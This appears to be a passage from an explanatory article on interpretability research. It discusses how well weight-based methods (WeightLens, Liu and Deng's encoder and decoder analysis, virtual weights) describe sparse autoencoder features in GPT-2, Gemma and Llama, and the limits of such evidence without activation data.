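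A correct but incomplete list of tokens should score high on clarity and low on purity. One feature in layer 3 activates on Python code that draws graphs with the library matplotlib. WeightLens describes it with the token "receptor", which does activate it. An earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" also has a strong virtual weight to the layer 3 feature, but the validation step discards those words because they do not activate the layer 3 feature on their own. The step that removes "Penh" therefore also removes the best clue to what this feature does, because it cannot distinguish interference from a connection that needs more context.

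WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2, 32.7 percent in Gemma and 25.4 percent in Llama. In Gemma, the middle layers had the fewest validated descriptions. A feature in layer 12 responds to things that the text has already mentioned or marked with words such as "this" and "former". This pattern is not visible in any single token, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues found it only by running the model on real text and tracing which earlier tokens contributed through attention.

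### What a feature writes

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use weights to study SAE features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They take the dot products of a feature's encoder row with all the token embeddings and of its decoder column with all the output vectors. To judge whether the best-matching tokens form a coherent group, they measure how similar the tokens' spellings and embeddings are and how concentrated the scores are on a few tokens.

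About a quarter of the features in Gemma and 21 percent of those in Llama passed all the tests on the output side. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer in each model, but the trends across layers were stable when they varied the cutoffs. In Llama, the share of features that pass on the input side is high in early layers and soon falls to almost nothing, while the share that pass on the output side rises from near zero to over 50 percent in the last layer. In Gemma, both shares are high in the early and late layers and low in the middle. Gemma uses the same vectors for embeddings and outputs, and its SAEs have similar encoder and decoder vectors, with an average cosine of about 0.8 in most layers of the 9-billion-parameter model. The average is well below that in Llama's SAEs, so the choice between inspecting the encoder or the decoder vector matters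 much more there.

A language model's judgments, given only the top five tokens, mostly matched the classification. This supports the measure of coherence but does not show whether the features respond to those tokens, a distinction that matters for "Penh" and "Gaulle".

To test for causal effects, Liu and Deng set single features to zero on text that strongly activated them. The score of the token that best matched the feature's decoder column changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for incoherent features with decoder columns of similar length. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because removing a vector that has a large dot product with a token's output vector directly changes that token's score. The change in the whole distribution of predictions is more informative. Its median KL divergence was 0.02 to 0.38, compared with 0.005 or less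 for the incoherent features. The coherent features evidently affect the output on text where they are active.

The test does not cover the encoder side, as Liu and Deng acknowledge, because setting a feature to zero removes its output but does not show what activates it.

The researchers also looked for features that direct attention in the next layer. They calculated how much attention each feature would give to every other feature in the dictionary, and called a feature a query specialist if ten features received more than 95 percent of its attention in some head. In Gemma 2 9B, 54 percent of features were query specialists, compared with 10 percent in Llama. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention far more than removing a similar non-specialist feature.

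Interference is a particular concern here because the calculation compares each feature with 16,384 or 32,768 others, most of which would never be active in the same text. A feature's ten strongest matches may therefore include accidental ones that never occur alongside it. The removal test measured how much attention changed, but not whether it had gone to the predicted features, so it is better evidence that specialists affect attention than of which features they direct it to.

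### Claims that weights can support

A virtual weight measures how much one component, when active, would directly change another, ignoring any rescaling by normalization. "IN" raises the score of "utions", but whether the model predicts "utions" after "IN" also depends on everything else that contributes to the score.

A virtual weight near zero is more conclusive than a large one because it rules out a direct connection between two components on every possible text, although the first component may still affect the second through others in between. A large weight only makes a direct connection possible. Whether the model uses it depends on whether the first component is ever active, whether other inputs cancel its contribution, as with the positions, and whether the second component is near its threshold. Checking these conditions requires activations, and deciding whether the connection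 helps also requires the tokens that came next.

Even then, the answer applies only to the kind of text measured. A connection that ordinary text never activates is still in the model, and an unusual input might activate it. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think researchers can probably ignore interference when studying a model's alignment, but they are not fully convinced.

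The one-layer transformer shows that training can leave large, harmful virtual weights in a language model. We can't infer from it how common they are in large models, which have wider residual streams but also represent far more features. The one-layer transformer also lacks later layers, which could correct a harmful contribution or come to depend on it, and normalization, which makes a virtual weight's effect vary from token to token in a larger model. Measuring how helpful each weight is would also be impractical in a large model, since a dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion possible pairs.
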